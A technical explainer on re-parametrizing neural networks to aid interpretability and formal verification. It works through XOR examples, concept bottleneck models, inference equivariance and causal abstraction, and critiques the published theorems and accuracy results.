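# Re-parametrizing neural networks to make them easier to verify and interpret

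## What it means to re-parametrize a neural network

Re-parametrizing a neural network means expressing what it computes through a different set of parameters or intermediate quantities. A network that labels street scenes may use millions of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Re-parametrization replaces them with quantities that a person can read or a proof tool can handle, such as a named concept like "red light" or a weight that cannot be negative. Some researchers do this so that people can follow and predict a model's decisions, while others want to prove mathematically that a model never breaks a stated rule. The two groups share much of their vocabulary but often mean different things by it.

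The term "neural re-parametrization" in this sense comes from *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025). Researchers working on sparse weights, constrained matrices and formal proof developed their methods separately, and most do not use the term. Two better-known techniques have similar names but different aims. The reparameterization trick of variational autoencoders, from *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), rewrites a random draw as a fixed function of learned parameters and independent noise (z = μ + σε in the Gaussian case) so that gradients can pass through the sampling step during training. "Structural re-parameterization", from *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), merges the parallel branches of a trained image network into single convolutions so that the network runs faster.

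### Weights and the functions they compute

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each value it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Activations between the network's input and output are called hidden. A common choice for the nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters.

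The exclusive-or function, XOR, is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden ReLU units are enough:

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

| x1 | x2 | first hidden activation | second hidden activation | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

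Both biases are zero, and both outgoing weights (from the hidden units to the output) are 1. The formula also works for non-binary inputs, where it gives the distance between them, |x1 − x2|.

No linear model can compute XOR. For any function w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) sum to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). XOR's outputs sum to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. A model's function class is the set of input-output functions it can represent under some setting of its parameters, so XOR is outside the function class of linear models.

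In *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?*, Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019) call a setting of a network's weights and biases a parametrization and the function it computes its realization. A parametrization determines its realization, but many other parametrizations have the same one. In their simplest example, the last layer is all zeros, so the network outputs zero whatever the earlier weights are.

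### Exact rewriting

An exact rewriting changes the parameters and leaves the output the same on every input. In the XOR network, multiply the incoming weights of the first hidden unit by a positive number a, and divide its outgoing weight by a:

f(x1, x2) = (1/a) · relu(a·x1 − a·x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

With a = 4 and the input (1, 0), the first hidden activation changes from 1 to 4, but the outgoing weight is 0.25, so the unit still contributes 1 to the output. This works because relu(az) = a · relu(z) whenever a is positive. It fails when a = −1 because the first term becomes −relu(x2 − x1), which cancels the second, and the network outputs 0 for every input.

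In a larger ReLU network, every hidden unit can be rescaled independently in this way, provided its bias is also multiplied by a. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all weight settings that rescaling can reach the "ReLU scale orbit". Swapping two hidden units along with their weights also leaves the network's function unchanged. Reordering works for any activation function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, while rescaling fails for smooth S-shaped ones such as the sigmoid.

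The size of a single weight or activation in a ReLU network means little by itself, because it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Interpretations based on the network's largest weights therefore partly reflect that choice.

An exact rewriting can also change the shape of the network. For example, relu(z) + relu(−z) = 2·relu(z) − z, so one hidden unit plus a direct linear path from the inputs computes the same function as the two hidden units on the left. RepVGG does this kind of exact rewriting when it merges branches for speed.

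"On every input" is a strong condition, and it depends on which inputs count. Here is another two-unit network that computes XOR:

g(x1, x2) = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

The function g agrees with f on all four binary inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) f gives 0 and g gives 1. Replacing f with g is therefore an exact rewriting if the inputs are switches that are either on or off, but it produces a different model if they are sensor readings between 0 and 1.

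### Constrained parametrization

Suppose a designer wants the outgoing weights of the XOR network to stay positive. The designer can write each weight as exp(v) and train v, rather than train the weights freely and check them afterwards. Because exp(v) is positive for every real v, v can take any real value. Setting both v's to 0 makes both outgoing weights 1, which recovers the original network.

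Under this parametrization, the output is never negative on any input, because it is a sum of positive multiples of ReLU activations, which are themselves never negative. This argument doesn't depend on the trained values, so it holds before training, at every training step, and after retraining on new data. Constrained parametrizations are appealing because they provide this kind of guarantee. In general, a constrained parametrization expresses the weights as a function of free variables so that a chosen property holds for every setting of those variables.

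A re-parametrization that guarantees a property usually shrinks the class of functions the network can compute. No value of v gives the outgoing weight of −2 needed for g. Adding more hidden units does not help, because a network with one hidden ReLU layer and positive outgoing weights can only compute convex functions, meaning ones whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1), g rises and then falls, so it is not convex. The V-shaped f is convex, and the constrained network can still compute it.

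Some constraints cost nothing in this respect. Berner and colleagues restrict two-layer ReLU networks so that each hidden unit's largest incoming weight matches its largest outgoing weight in size, no two units point in the same direction, and certain weights are strictly positive. After adding two constant input coordinates and one hidden unit to make room, they show that the best fit available within the restricted set is at least as good as the best fit without the restriction. Rescaling explains why the balancing part is free for units that contribute to the output: for any such unit there is a value of a that evens out the two sides. (Their purpose was to understand training, and interpretability does not come into it.)

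### Factoring a model in two

The remaining kind of re-parametrization splits the model into a neural part that produces some quantities and a simple part that turns them into an answer. For XOR the obvious quantity is a single variable c with the name "the inputs differ":

c = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1), then y = c

A concept is a variable of this sort, meant to match something a person can name. The concept encoder computes the concept from the raw input, and the task predictor computes the answer from the concept. In an example this small, the task predictor doesn't need to compute anything further.

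*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a noisy version of XOR, a model that outputs 1 with probability σ(α(x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2) + β), where σ is the logistic function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The paper compares two users: a student who can reason only with linear formulas inside the σ, and a researcher who can also handle one term of the form max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). The researcher can reproduce the model, but the student cannot, because no linear function of x1 and x2 computes XOR. On binary inputs, however, x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 equals c, the XOR of x1 and x2. If the student is given c in place of x1 and x2, the model becomes σ(αc + β), which the student can reproduce because the formula inside the σ is now linear.

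The difficulty is now in the encoder, because understanding the student depends on c meaning what its name suggests, and nothing in the formula σ(αc + β) enforces that. For the input (0.3, 0.9), the ReLU encoder gives c = 0.6, and it is unclear what it would mean for "the inputs differ" to be 0.6 true.

It also matters which variable the designer picks, because a readable variable can be useless for predicting the answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) writes the factoring as P(C | X) followed by P(Y | C), for input X, concepts C and answer Y, and requires C to preserve the information that X carries about Y. If XOR's four input pairs are equally likely, "the inputs differ" preserves all of that information, which is one bit. "The first input is on" is just as readable but preserves none of it, because XOR is 1 half the time whether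 or not the first input is on.

The neural part can also produce the parameters of the simple model. Write y = s·x1 − s·x2, and let a network set s to 1 when x1 is larger than x2 and to −1 otherwise. For each input the user sees a linear formula with two weights, and over all the inputs together the formulas add up to XOR. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* covers both cases in one expression:

P(Y | X) = ∫ Σ_C P(Y | C; W) · P(C, W | X) dW

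The first factor is a transparent model, such as a linear one, that applies weights W to concepts C. The second is a neural network that generates those concepts and weights from the input. Barbiero and colleagues call this "neural generation and interpretable execution". In their example of a self-driving car at an intersection, a network estimates how true "ambulance" and "green light" are and assigns each a weight, such as 2 for the ambulance. A linear model then combines them into a decision about braking. Barbiero and colleagues call re-parametrization semantic when it turns raw variables into concepts, and functional when it turns one complicated function into a mixture of simple ones.

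Their definition of re-parametrization requires an "equivalent form" of the system that preserves its expressivity while leaving a person fewer variables to consider. This equivalence is weaker than the one in exact rewriting because it concerns only what the new kind of model can represent. A concept-based model trained to replace an opaque one is a new function that may give a different output on any given input, so test results for the old model do not carry over.

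### Two meanings of "verify"

Formally verifying a network means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a specified set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary testing, which checks one input at a time. Researchers most often study local robustness, the property that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given correctly classified example.

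For the XOR network, one such property is that f never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. We cannot test every such input because there are infinitely many. Let z = x1 − x2, which lies between −1 and 1. Each hidden activation is at most 1, so the output is at most 2, but this bound is too weak to prove the property. We can get a tighter bound because, on this interval, relu(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2 and relu(−z) never rises above the line (1 − z)/2. The two lines sum to 1, so f never exceeds 1.

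Real verifiers do this kind of bookkeeping through whole networks. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual contest, propagates linear bounds from layer to layer and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. Each tool in the contest receives a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. It earns 10 points for proving the property or producing a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Tools can run out of time because the problem is NP-hard in general (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026), and the running times of all known methods grow extremely fast in the worst cases.

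For Barbiero's group, verifying a model means checking that a user's predictions agree with it. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* counts a system as interpretable to a user who can "accurately forecast the system outputs", and formalizes this condition as inference equivariance. For XOR, a person whose rule is "1 when the inputs differ" can check it against all four rows of the truth table and find that it fits. The group's 2026 paper adds that this ability is "essential (but not enough)", because someone can predict outputs correctly without understanding how the model produces them.

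Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the other. A proof that f never exceeds 1 does not help anyone guess its value at (0.3, 0.9), and a person who has matched all four rows of the table still has no proof about (0.5, 0.5), where f and g differ. The two senses can be combined only if somebody writes the user's rule as a formula h, because a formal verifier can then try to prove that f(x) = h(x) for every x in a given set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach, applying formal verifiers to the search for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections that suffice for a particular behaviour.

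Papers on concept-based models often describe their designs as verifiable, and they usually mean verifiable by a user. *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, for example, has a theorem on the "bounded verification of interpretability", which bounds the number of steps needed to compare a model's inferences with a person's. The theorem is not a safety proof of the kind that α,β-CROWN produces.

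## Why fewer, named intermediate quantities are easier to check

Concept-based models are supposed to be easier to check because a person has fewer cases to go through. Barbiero and colleagues made this argument in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* and turned it into a theorem in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (August 2025). They consider a model interpretable to someone who can predict its outputs. To be certain of predicting a model with n binary variables, that person has to check all 2^n combinations of values. But if the answer depends on the input only through K binary concepts, checking 2^K combinations is enough.

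### Inference equivariance

In the running example in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat. The thermostat has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10. With the wheel at 6, the display shows 1 and he is too hot. With the wheel at 4, it shows 2 and he is comfortable. He doesn't know how the device works, but he can reason that position 6 means high heat and that high heat is uncomfortable. At both settings, he reaches the same conclusion as he would by translating the number on the display into comfort.

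To state this in general, let m be the model, let h be the rule the person uses, and let τ be a translation from the model's variables into the person's. The model is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

In other words, both routes through this diagram must end at the same place:

```
model's input   --- m --->   model's output
      |                            |
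      τ                            τ
      |                            |
      v                            v
person's input  --- h --->   person's output
```

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, which is exactly what inference equivariance means. In the *Foundations of Interpretable Models* version of the example, a model receives a black zero as the pair (0, 0) and outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person who translates the pair first gets "not a one, not red" and also concludes that the digit is even.

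Under this definition, interpretability is relative to a user and comes in degrees, because the diagram may commute for some inputs and not for others. The definition is harder to satisfy with a surrogate model, a simpler model that researchers fit to an opaque one in order to explain it. Two diagrams then have to commute, one between the original and the surrogate and one between the surrogate and the person.

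Barbiero and colleagues say that any function is interpretable in principle, since some choice of τ and h will make the diagram commute. This condition is too easy to meet if τ can be anything. If τ converts each input directly into the model's answer and h simply repeats what it is given, the diagram commutes for every model, but the person learns nothing.

They therefore require the translation to be sound, meaning that it replaces a word with another that is true of the same objects. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not, because an apple can be red without being the digit one.

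### Counting the rows

Checking the condition for every input means writing out the model's whole table, with one row for each combination of input values. The number of rows doubles with each binary variable:

| Binary variables | Rows | Time at one row per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 seconds |
| 8 | 256 | about 4 minutes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 34 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |
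| 266 | 1.2 × 10^80 | 4 × 10^72 years |

Both *Foundations of Interpretable Models* and its 2026 successor claim that an image of 10 × 10 binary pixels needs more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. It needs about 10^30 rows, which is about 50 orders of magnitude fewer than the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms. Exceeding that estimate takes 266 binary variables, so the smallest square image that would do so has 17 × 17 pixels. The mistake doesn't damage the argument, because nobody can check 10^30 rows either.

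Concepts shorten the table if the answer depends on nothing else. Barbiero and colleagues write this condition as

I(Y; X | C) = 0

where X is the input, C the concepts and Y the answer. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The version with C after the bar measures how much X adds for someone who already knows the concepts, and the condition sets that to zero. When the encoder computes C from X by a fixed function, the chain rule of information theory gives

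I(Y; X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

so the condition holds exactly when the concepts preserve all of the input's information about the answer. In the XOR example, the second term is 0 for "the inputs differ" and 1 for "the first input is on".

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* describes a Markovian property of interpretability, which means that a person can understand one step of a computation from its immediate inputs, without tracing those inputs back to their origin. If a model computes eight binary concepts from 100 binary pixels, and then computes its answer from those concepts, a table of 256 rows covers the step from concepts to answer.

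### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of *Foundations of Interpretable Models* states that, for a task Y with D input features, a person can verify inference equivariance in fewer than exp(D) steps if and only if three conditions hold. There must be K < D concepts that preserve the input's information about Y, Y must depend on the input only through these concepts, and the translation must be sound for every concept and for the task.

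The "if" half of the theorem relies on counting the table's rows. There are at most 2^K combinations of concept values, and 2^K is less than exp(K), which is less than exp(D). This is correct for binary concepts, but the theorem lets a concept take any whole-number value. Eight concepts with ten possible values each give 100 million rows. Many concept encoders output a probability between 0 and 1, so the table is not finite unless the values are rounded first.

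The "only if" half is weaker. Its proof supposes that K is at least D and asserts that the person then needs exp(K) steps, which contradicts the assumption of fewer than exp(D). (The proof also swaps the labels of its two halves, calling the "if" part necessity.) But the person needs that many steps only if the only way to check a function is to list every row of its table. Consider a medical score that adds a fixed number of points for each of 100 yes/no symptoms. All 100 symptoms matter, so the full table has about 10^30 rows. Someone who knows that the score is linear can check it on 101 patients, one with no symptoms and one with each symptom alone. If the person's own rule is also linear and agrees with the score on those patients, it agrees on all patients, because the difference between the two rules is linear, and a linear function that is zero for those 101 patients is zero everywhere.

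In general, D + 1 evaluations are enough to determine a linear function of D inputs. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* makes nearly the same point when it says the effort of understanding a system grows only linearly if its variables act independently. So few evaluations are enough because a person already knows the function's form from reading the model's formula. The row count doesn't reflect this knowledge.

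The theorem's requirement on K is also easy to satisfy. The answer of any deterministic classifier is itself a concept that preserves everything the input reveals about that answer. The XOR concept "the inputs differ" was an example. With that concept, the task predictor's table has only two rows, and the encoder does all the computation. A short table is therefore poor evidence that a person can follow the model, unless the concepts are simpler to recognise than the answer.

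### The unchecked encoder

In the model with 100 pixels and eight concepts, each of the 256 rows stands for about 5 × 10^27 images on average. Barbiero and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a check on one image carries over to every image with the same concept values. However, this is true only for the last step. Fully checking that the encoder assigns the right concept values to every image again takes a table with 10^30 rows, now with eight output columns. Their revised definition, concept-based inference equivariance, still requires the diagram to commute for every raw input X. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* acknowledges that concept generation "requires a separate verification procedure".

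The gap matters most to someone who sees the image but not the concept values. Suppose the encoder agrees with a human observer on each of the eight concepts 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then agrees on all eight for 0.99^8, or about 92%, of images. For the other 8%, the observer may predict the wrong output even when applying the task predictor perfectly.

Formal verification cannot easily close this gap, because it needs the property as a formula and nobody has a formula for "the picture contains an ambulance". In practice, people test the encoder by comparing its outputs with human labels on a sample of images. Even good final answers are weak evidence that the encoder is correct, because it can swap the meanings of two concepts while the predictor compensates for the swap (a reasoning shortcut, which a later section covers). The factoring does, however, provide a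 predictor that a person can check completely, and it ties encoder errors to named concepts. An engineer can look at a photograph and see that the value for "ambulance" is wrong, but cannot do the same for the 400th hidden activation.

### Checking without the full table

A model with 30 binary concepts is small by the standards of image recognition, but its table has about a billion rows. Barbiero and colleagues propose to shorten the table further by composing the predictor from small parts, each with few inputs. If each part has two inputs, 30 concepts can be combined using 29 parts with four rows each, for a total of 116 rows. Their own illustration splits a three-input function into two two-input parts, which saves nothing because both versions have eight rows. The saving depends on the task splitting in this way and on every intermediate result having a name that the person understands.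 Many functions of 30 variables need far more than 29 two-input parts.

A person who can accept less than certainty can test fewer inputs, chosen at random. Suppose the person's predictions are wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs that occur in use. The chance that N independent random tests all come out right is (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1% and N = 299 this is just under 5%, so 299 correct predictions in a row support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. The formula doesn't depend on the number of input variables, so these figures are the same for ten pixels and for ten million.

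Random testing therefore weakens the claim that verification is intractable without concepts, at least when the goal is to predict ordinary cases. But it leaves rare inputs untested, and a dangerous failure may well be rare. Its guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs in use come from a different distribution than the test inputs, whereas a complete table remains correct however the inputs change.

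*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* also argues that a thermostat with 100 knobs would overwhelm its user, because people can handle only about 7 ± 2 variables at a time. That figure comes from George Miller's 1956 article on the limits of human information processing, and later research puts the limit lower. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, estimated it at about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items remembered as one. A 2005 experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues is closer to the present problem. People interpreted graphs in which several variables interacted, and their accuracy fell to chance at five variables.

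These limits apply to reasoning about several variables together, not to reading a linear formula one term at a time or checking a table one row at a time. Seven binary concepts give a table of only 128 rows, which is easy to check exhaustively, but if the concepts all interact, seven are probably too many to understand at once. The row count measures only how hard the table is to check.

### The four symmetries

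The January 2026 version of *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* revises the group's definition. It gives three reasons why predicting a model's outputs is not enough: checking every input is intractable, many translations are unsound, and a person can match a model's outputs with a rule that works quite differently from the model. The paper adds a condition for each reason, making four in total, and calls them all symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

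| Symmetry | Condition | An approach the paper rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The person's predictions match the model's after translation | none named |
| Information invariance | A compressed variable Z keeps all of the input's information about the answer | scoring the importance of individual pixels |
| Concept-closure invariance | Each concept applies to the same objects in the model's vocabulary and in the person's | a decision tree that splits on pixel intensities |
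| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a family of functions that the person can reason about | a concept model whose task predictor is a deep network |

Structural invariance is the largest change, and the student and the researcher from the XOR example differ in this respect. In medicine, the required structure may be that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. An unconstrained deep network fails this test however accurate it is. The condition also fills a gap in the table-counting argument, because someone who knows a predictor is linear can check it with D + 1 evaluations. The paper doesn't make this connection and still describes the check as filling in a table.

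The information invariance argument is the same as the earlier compression argument, except that it requires Z to have much lower entropy than X. Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a variable's value. The paper concludes that the table for Z is exponentially smaller, but this does not follow from lower entropy. A variable has low entropy when a few of its values account for nearly all cases, but the table still needs a row for each rare value.

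Much current work does not meet these conditions. According to Barbiero and colleagues, researchers on concept-based models have focused on matching human vocabulary and neglected structure, so their predictors are either arbitrary networks or weak linear classifiers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of trained networks, have the opposite problem and often end up with too many features that match no human concept.

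Barbiero and colleagues answer three objections. One, from Kevin Murphy's 2023 machine learning textbook, is that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to a user, so a single definition can give different results for different people. This fairly answers the charge of ignoring users, but the difficulty is now describing what a given user can reason about, and they take that description as given.

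Another objection is that four symmetries may not be enough, since properties such as simplicity have no agreed formal definition. They reply that the four cover the properties researchers have already discussed, and that others can be added later. But allowing additions makes it hard to refute the claim that the symmetries are sufficient, because any missing property can become a fifth symmetry. They present the claim as a hypothesis and call on other researchers to validate it formally.

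The remaining objection is that the mathematics comes from category theory, the abstract study of structures and the maps between them, which few people in the field know. The paper accepts this as a drawback of rigour and argues that the examples convey the ideas without the mathematics.

### Comparison with causal abstraction

The commuting diagram comes from work on causal models. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) used one to define when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, extended the definition to the kinds of intervention that researchers perform on neural networks. A causal model in their sense is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces some of these rules, for example by fixing a hidden unit at 1. A high-level model M*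 is an exact transformation of a low-level model M if

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

for every intervention I in a chosen set. Solve returns the values of all the variables, τ translates low-level values into high-level ones, and ω translates interventions.

The two-unit XOR network f from the previous section shows how this differs from predicting outputs. A plausible account is that f computes "p or q", where p means "only the first input is on" and q means "only the second input is on". This account predicts all four rows of the truth table. To test it further, we match p to the first hidden unit and q to the second, then perform an interchange intervention, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as swapping a representation computed for one input into the model while it processes another. We copy the first unit's activation from the input (1, 0), where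 it is 1, into a run on (0, 1), where the second unit is also 1. The network outputs 1 + 1 = 2, but "p or q" is still 1.

The account makes only correct predictions but is wrong about the mechanism, because the network adds where the account has "or". The strict form of the test in *Parasite Features* (2026) requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of source and base inputs. The account fails on one of the 16 pairs here when the first unit is swapped. Researchers often report the proportion of interventions that agree, which is 15/16 here, or about 94%. Replacing "p or q" with "p + q" in the account raises it to 100%.

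The group's papers differ on whether interpretability needs this kind of test. The formal definition in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* covers both observing a variable and intervening on it, which brings it close to causal abstraction. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* states the condition only for inputs and outputs, and the account with "or" satisfies it. It also suggests that its definition "might even generalise" the causal one. For a deterministic model, the causal definition seems to be the more general one, because Geiger and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests, such as comparing inputs and outputs, as abstraction by a chain of two variables.

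*Foundations of Interpretable Models* also claims the advantage of avoiding assumptions such as access to the factors that generated the data. This is a weak argument against Geiger and colleagues, because their low-level variables can be the network's own units, which researchers can read and change exactly.

Geiger and colleagues want algorithms that people can understand, but their definition of causal abstraction doesn't refer to a person. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful". Barbiero's group excludes such cases by requiring interpretations to use concepts and structures that a particular person already has.

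Both approaches are unreliable when the map that translates between network and algorithm is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, with no limit on the map's complexity, nearly any network can be aligned with any algorithm. The proof assumes, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) summarises, that the network solves the task, is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and has roughly invertible functions between its layers. In experiments with flexible maps, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports near-perfect alignment even for networks that could not do the task. With linear maps, alignment approached perfect only as training made the network competent, so an alignment found with a restricted map is better evidence about the network.

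A sound translation in Barbiero's sense is similarly restricted, since it only replaces one word with another and cannot contain a hidden computation. The concept encoder, however, is usually a deep network and can compute almost anything before it outputs the first named concept.

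## Predictions routed through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the task predictor receives only the concept values. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and its usual form. Other groups had built similar models to recognise faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end networks, which predict the answer directly from pixels, soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and adding a penalty during training that pulls each unit towards a human label for its concept.

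In terms of probabilities, the model computes

P(Y | X) = Σ_C P(C | X) · P(Y | C)

where the sum runs over every combination of concept values. With 112 yes/no concepts the sum has about 5 × 10^33 terms, so most models skip it. The encoder g outputs one number per concept, usually a probability, and the task predictor f takes those numbers directly, which gives the answer f(g(x)). A probability such as 0.83 can carry more information than a yes or a no, and this is one source of leakage, which the next section covers.

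### Correcting a concept

Suppose a model grades knee X-rays from three concepts with a linear task predictor, and a positive score means "severe arthritis":

score = 3 · narrowing + 2 · spur + 1 · calcification − 2

| Concept | Weight | Encoder's value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joint space narrowing | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| bone spur | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
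| calcification | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| constant | | | −2 | −2 |
| **score** | | | **0.8** | **−1.0** |

A radiologist sees on the X-ray that the "spur" is an image artefact and sets its value to 0. The score falls by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and the answer flips to "not severe". Setting either of the other two concepts to 0 instead would not flip the answer. Researchers call such an edit a test-time intervention. It needs no retraining, and with a linear predictor the user can work out its effect by hand.

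In an ordinary network, a researcher can train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's activations, but even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change that concept without changing anything else. Probes were also less accurate than bottleneck models in Koh's experiments, with an average error of 9.3% on bird attributes compared with about 3%.

The edit changes a value inside the model, not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for swelling can still improve the prediction, but the change in the prediction doesn't show what would happen if a doctor treated the swelling.

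### Training the two parts

Each training example consists of an input x, concept labels c and an answer y. The joint loss adds up, over all examples,

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j)

L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_j measures the error in concept j, and λ sets how heavily the concept errors are weighted. With λ close to 0, the concept units can take any values that help predict the answer, and the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows, the concept labels increasingly determine what the encoder learns.

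Joint training minimises this loss. Sequential training, which corresponds to a very large λ, fits the encoder to the concept labels, freezes it, and then trains the predictor on the encoder's outputs. Independent training uses the true concept labels as inputs to train the predictor, so the predictor receives the encoder's mistakes only when the model is in use.

Koh and colleagues compared the schemes on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade. The other was to identify 200 bird species in the CUB dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray figures below are root-mean-square errors in the grade.

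| Model | X-ray error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network with concept labels as an extra training target | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Most of the bottleneck's apparent accuracy gain on X-rays seems to come from the extra labels, since a network that learns from the same labels without having to route its answer through them does nearly as well (last row). Compared with that network on birds, the bottleneck raises the error rate from 16.2% to 19.9%, or 3.7 percentage points, even with the best scheme.

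The bottleneck did help when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network's error rate in identifying species was then 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds and the encoder is less likely to rely on any one of them. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and testing.

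To simulate a radiologist's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept values with the dataset's labels. Two replacements cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, because its predictor had learned from true labels. A joint model with λ = 0.01, which gave the concepts little weight, got slightly worse after corrections. Corrections also helped less when the X-ray predictor was linear than when it was a small neural network, a result the researchers could not explain. So the predictor that is easiest to read may not be the one that correction improves most.

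The bird results make the method look better than it is. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same labels. Correcting all of a bird's attributes therefore comes close to telling the model its species.

### Accuracy since 2020

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) attributes the usual loss of accuracy to an incomplete set of concepts. People can rarely list everything in an image that bears on the answer, and whatever they leave out cannot reach the predictor.

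Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss relative to a linear classifier that uses the output of the same pretrained image encoder directly, without concepts. Their bottleneck models get concept values from a vision-language model, which scores how well a phrase matches an image.

| Image encoder | Task | Without concepts | With concepts |
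|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older) | 100 object classes | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 365 kinds of scene | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| Perception Encoder (newer) | 100 object classes | 96.6% | 96.1% |

A bottleneck thus lowers accuracy by half a point to twelve points. Accuracy also depends on the vision-language model. With ResNet-50 on the object classes, switching from SAIL to SigLIP raised it from about 85.5% to 90.1%. Distillation, in which the task predictor learns to imitate the classifier that has no concepts, also contributes to the accuracy in the first row. Without distillation, accuracy was 82.3%.

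High accuracy doesn't show that a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and a bottleneck model with a linear encoder and a linear predictor still scored above 85% on the object classes. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single linear layer, so the predictor can undo whatever the concept layer did, provided that layer kept enough of the image encoder's information. Several influential designs have this structure. When Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the concept encoder, meaningless concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, but it remained far above the 1% expected from guessing.

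### Where the concept labels come from

Human annotation is the most direct source of concept labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with m concepts needs m times the annotation. The full CUB dataset has 312 attributes, so labelling its photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements, compared with 11,788 for the species alone. Derm7pt, a set of 2,022 skin images with seven concepts, needs about 14,000.

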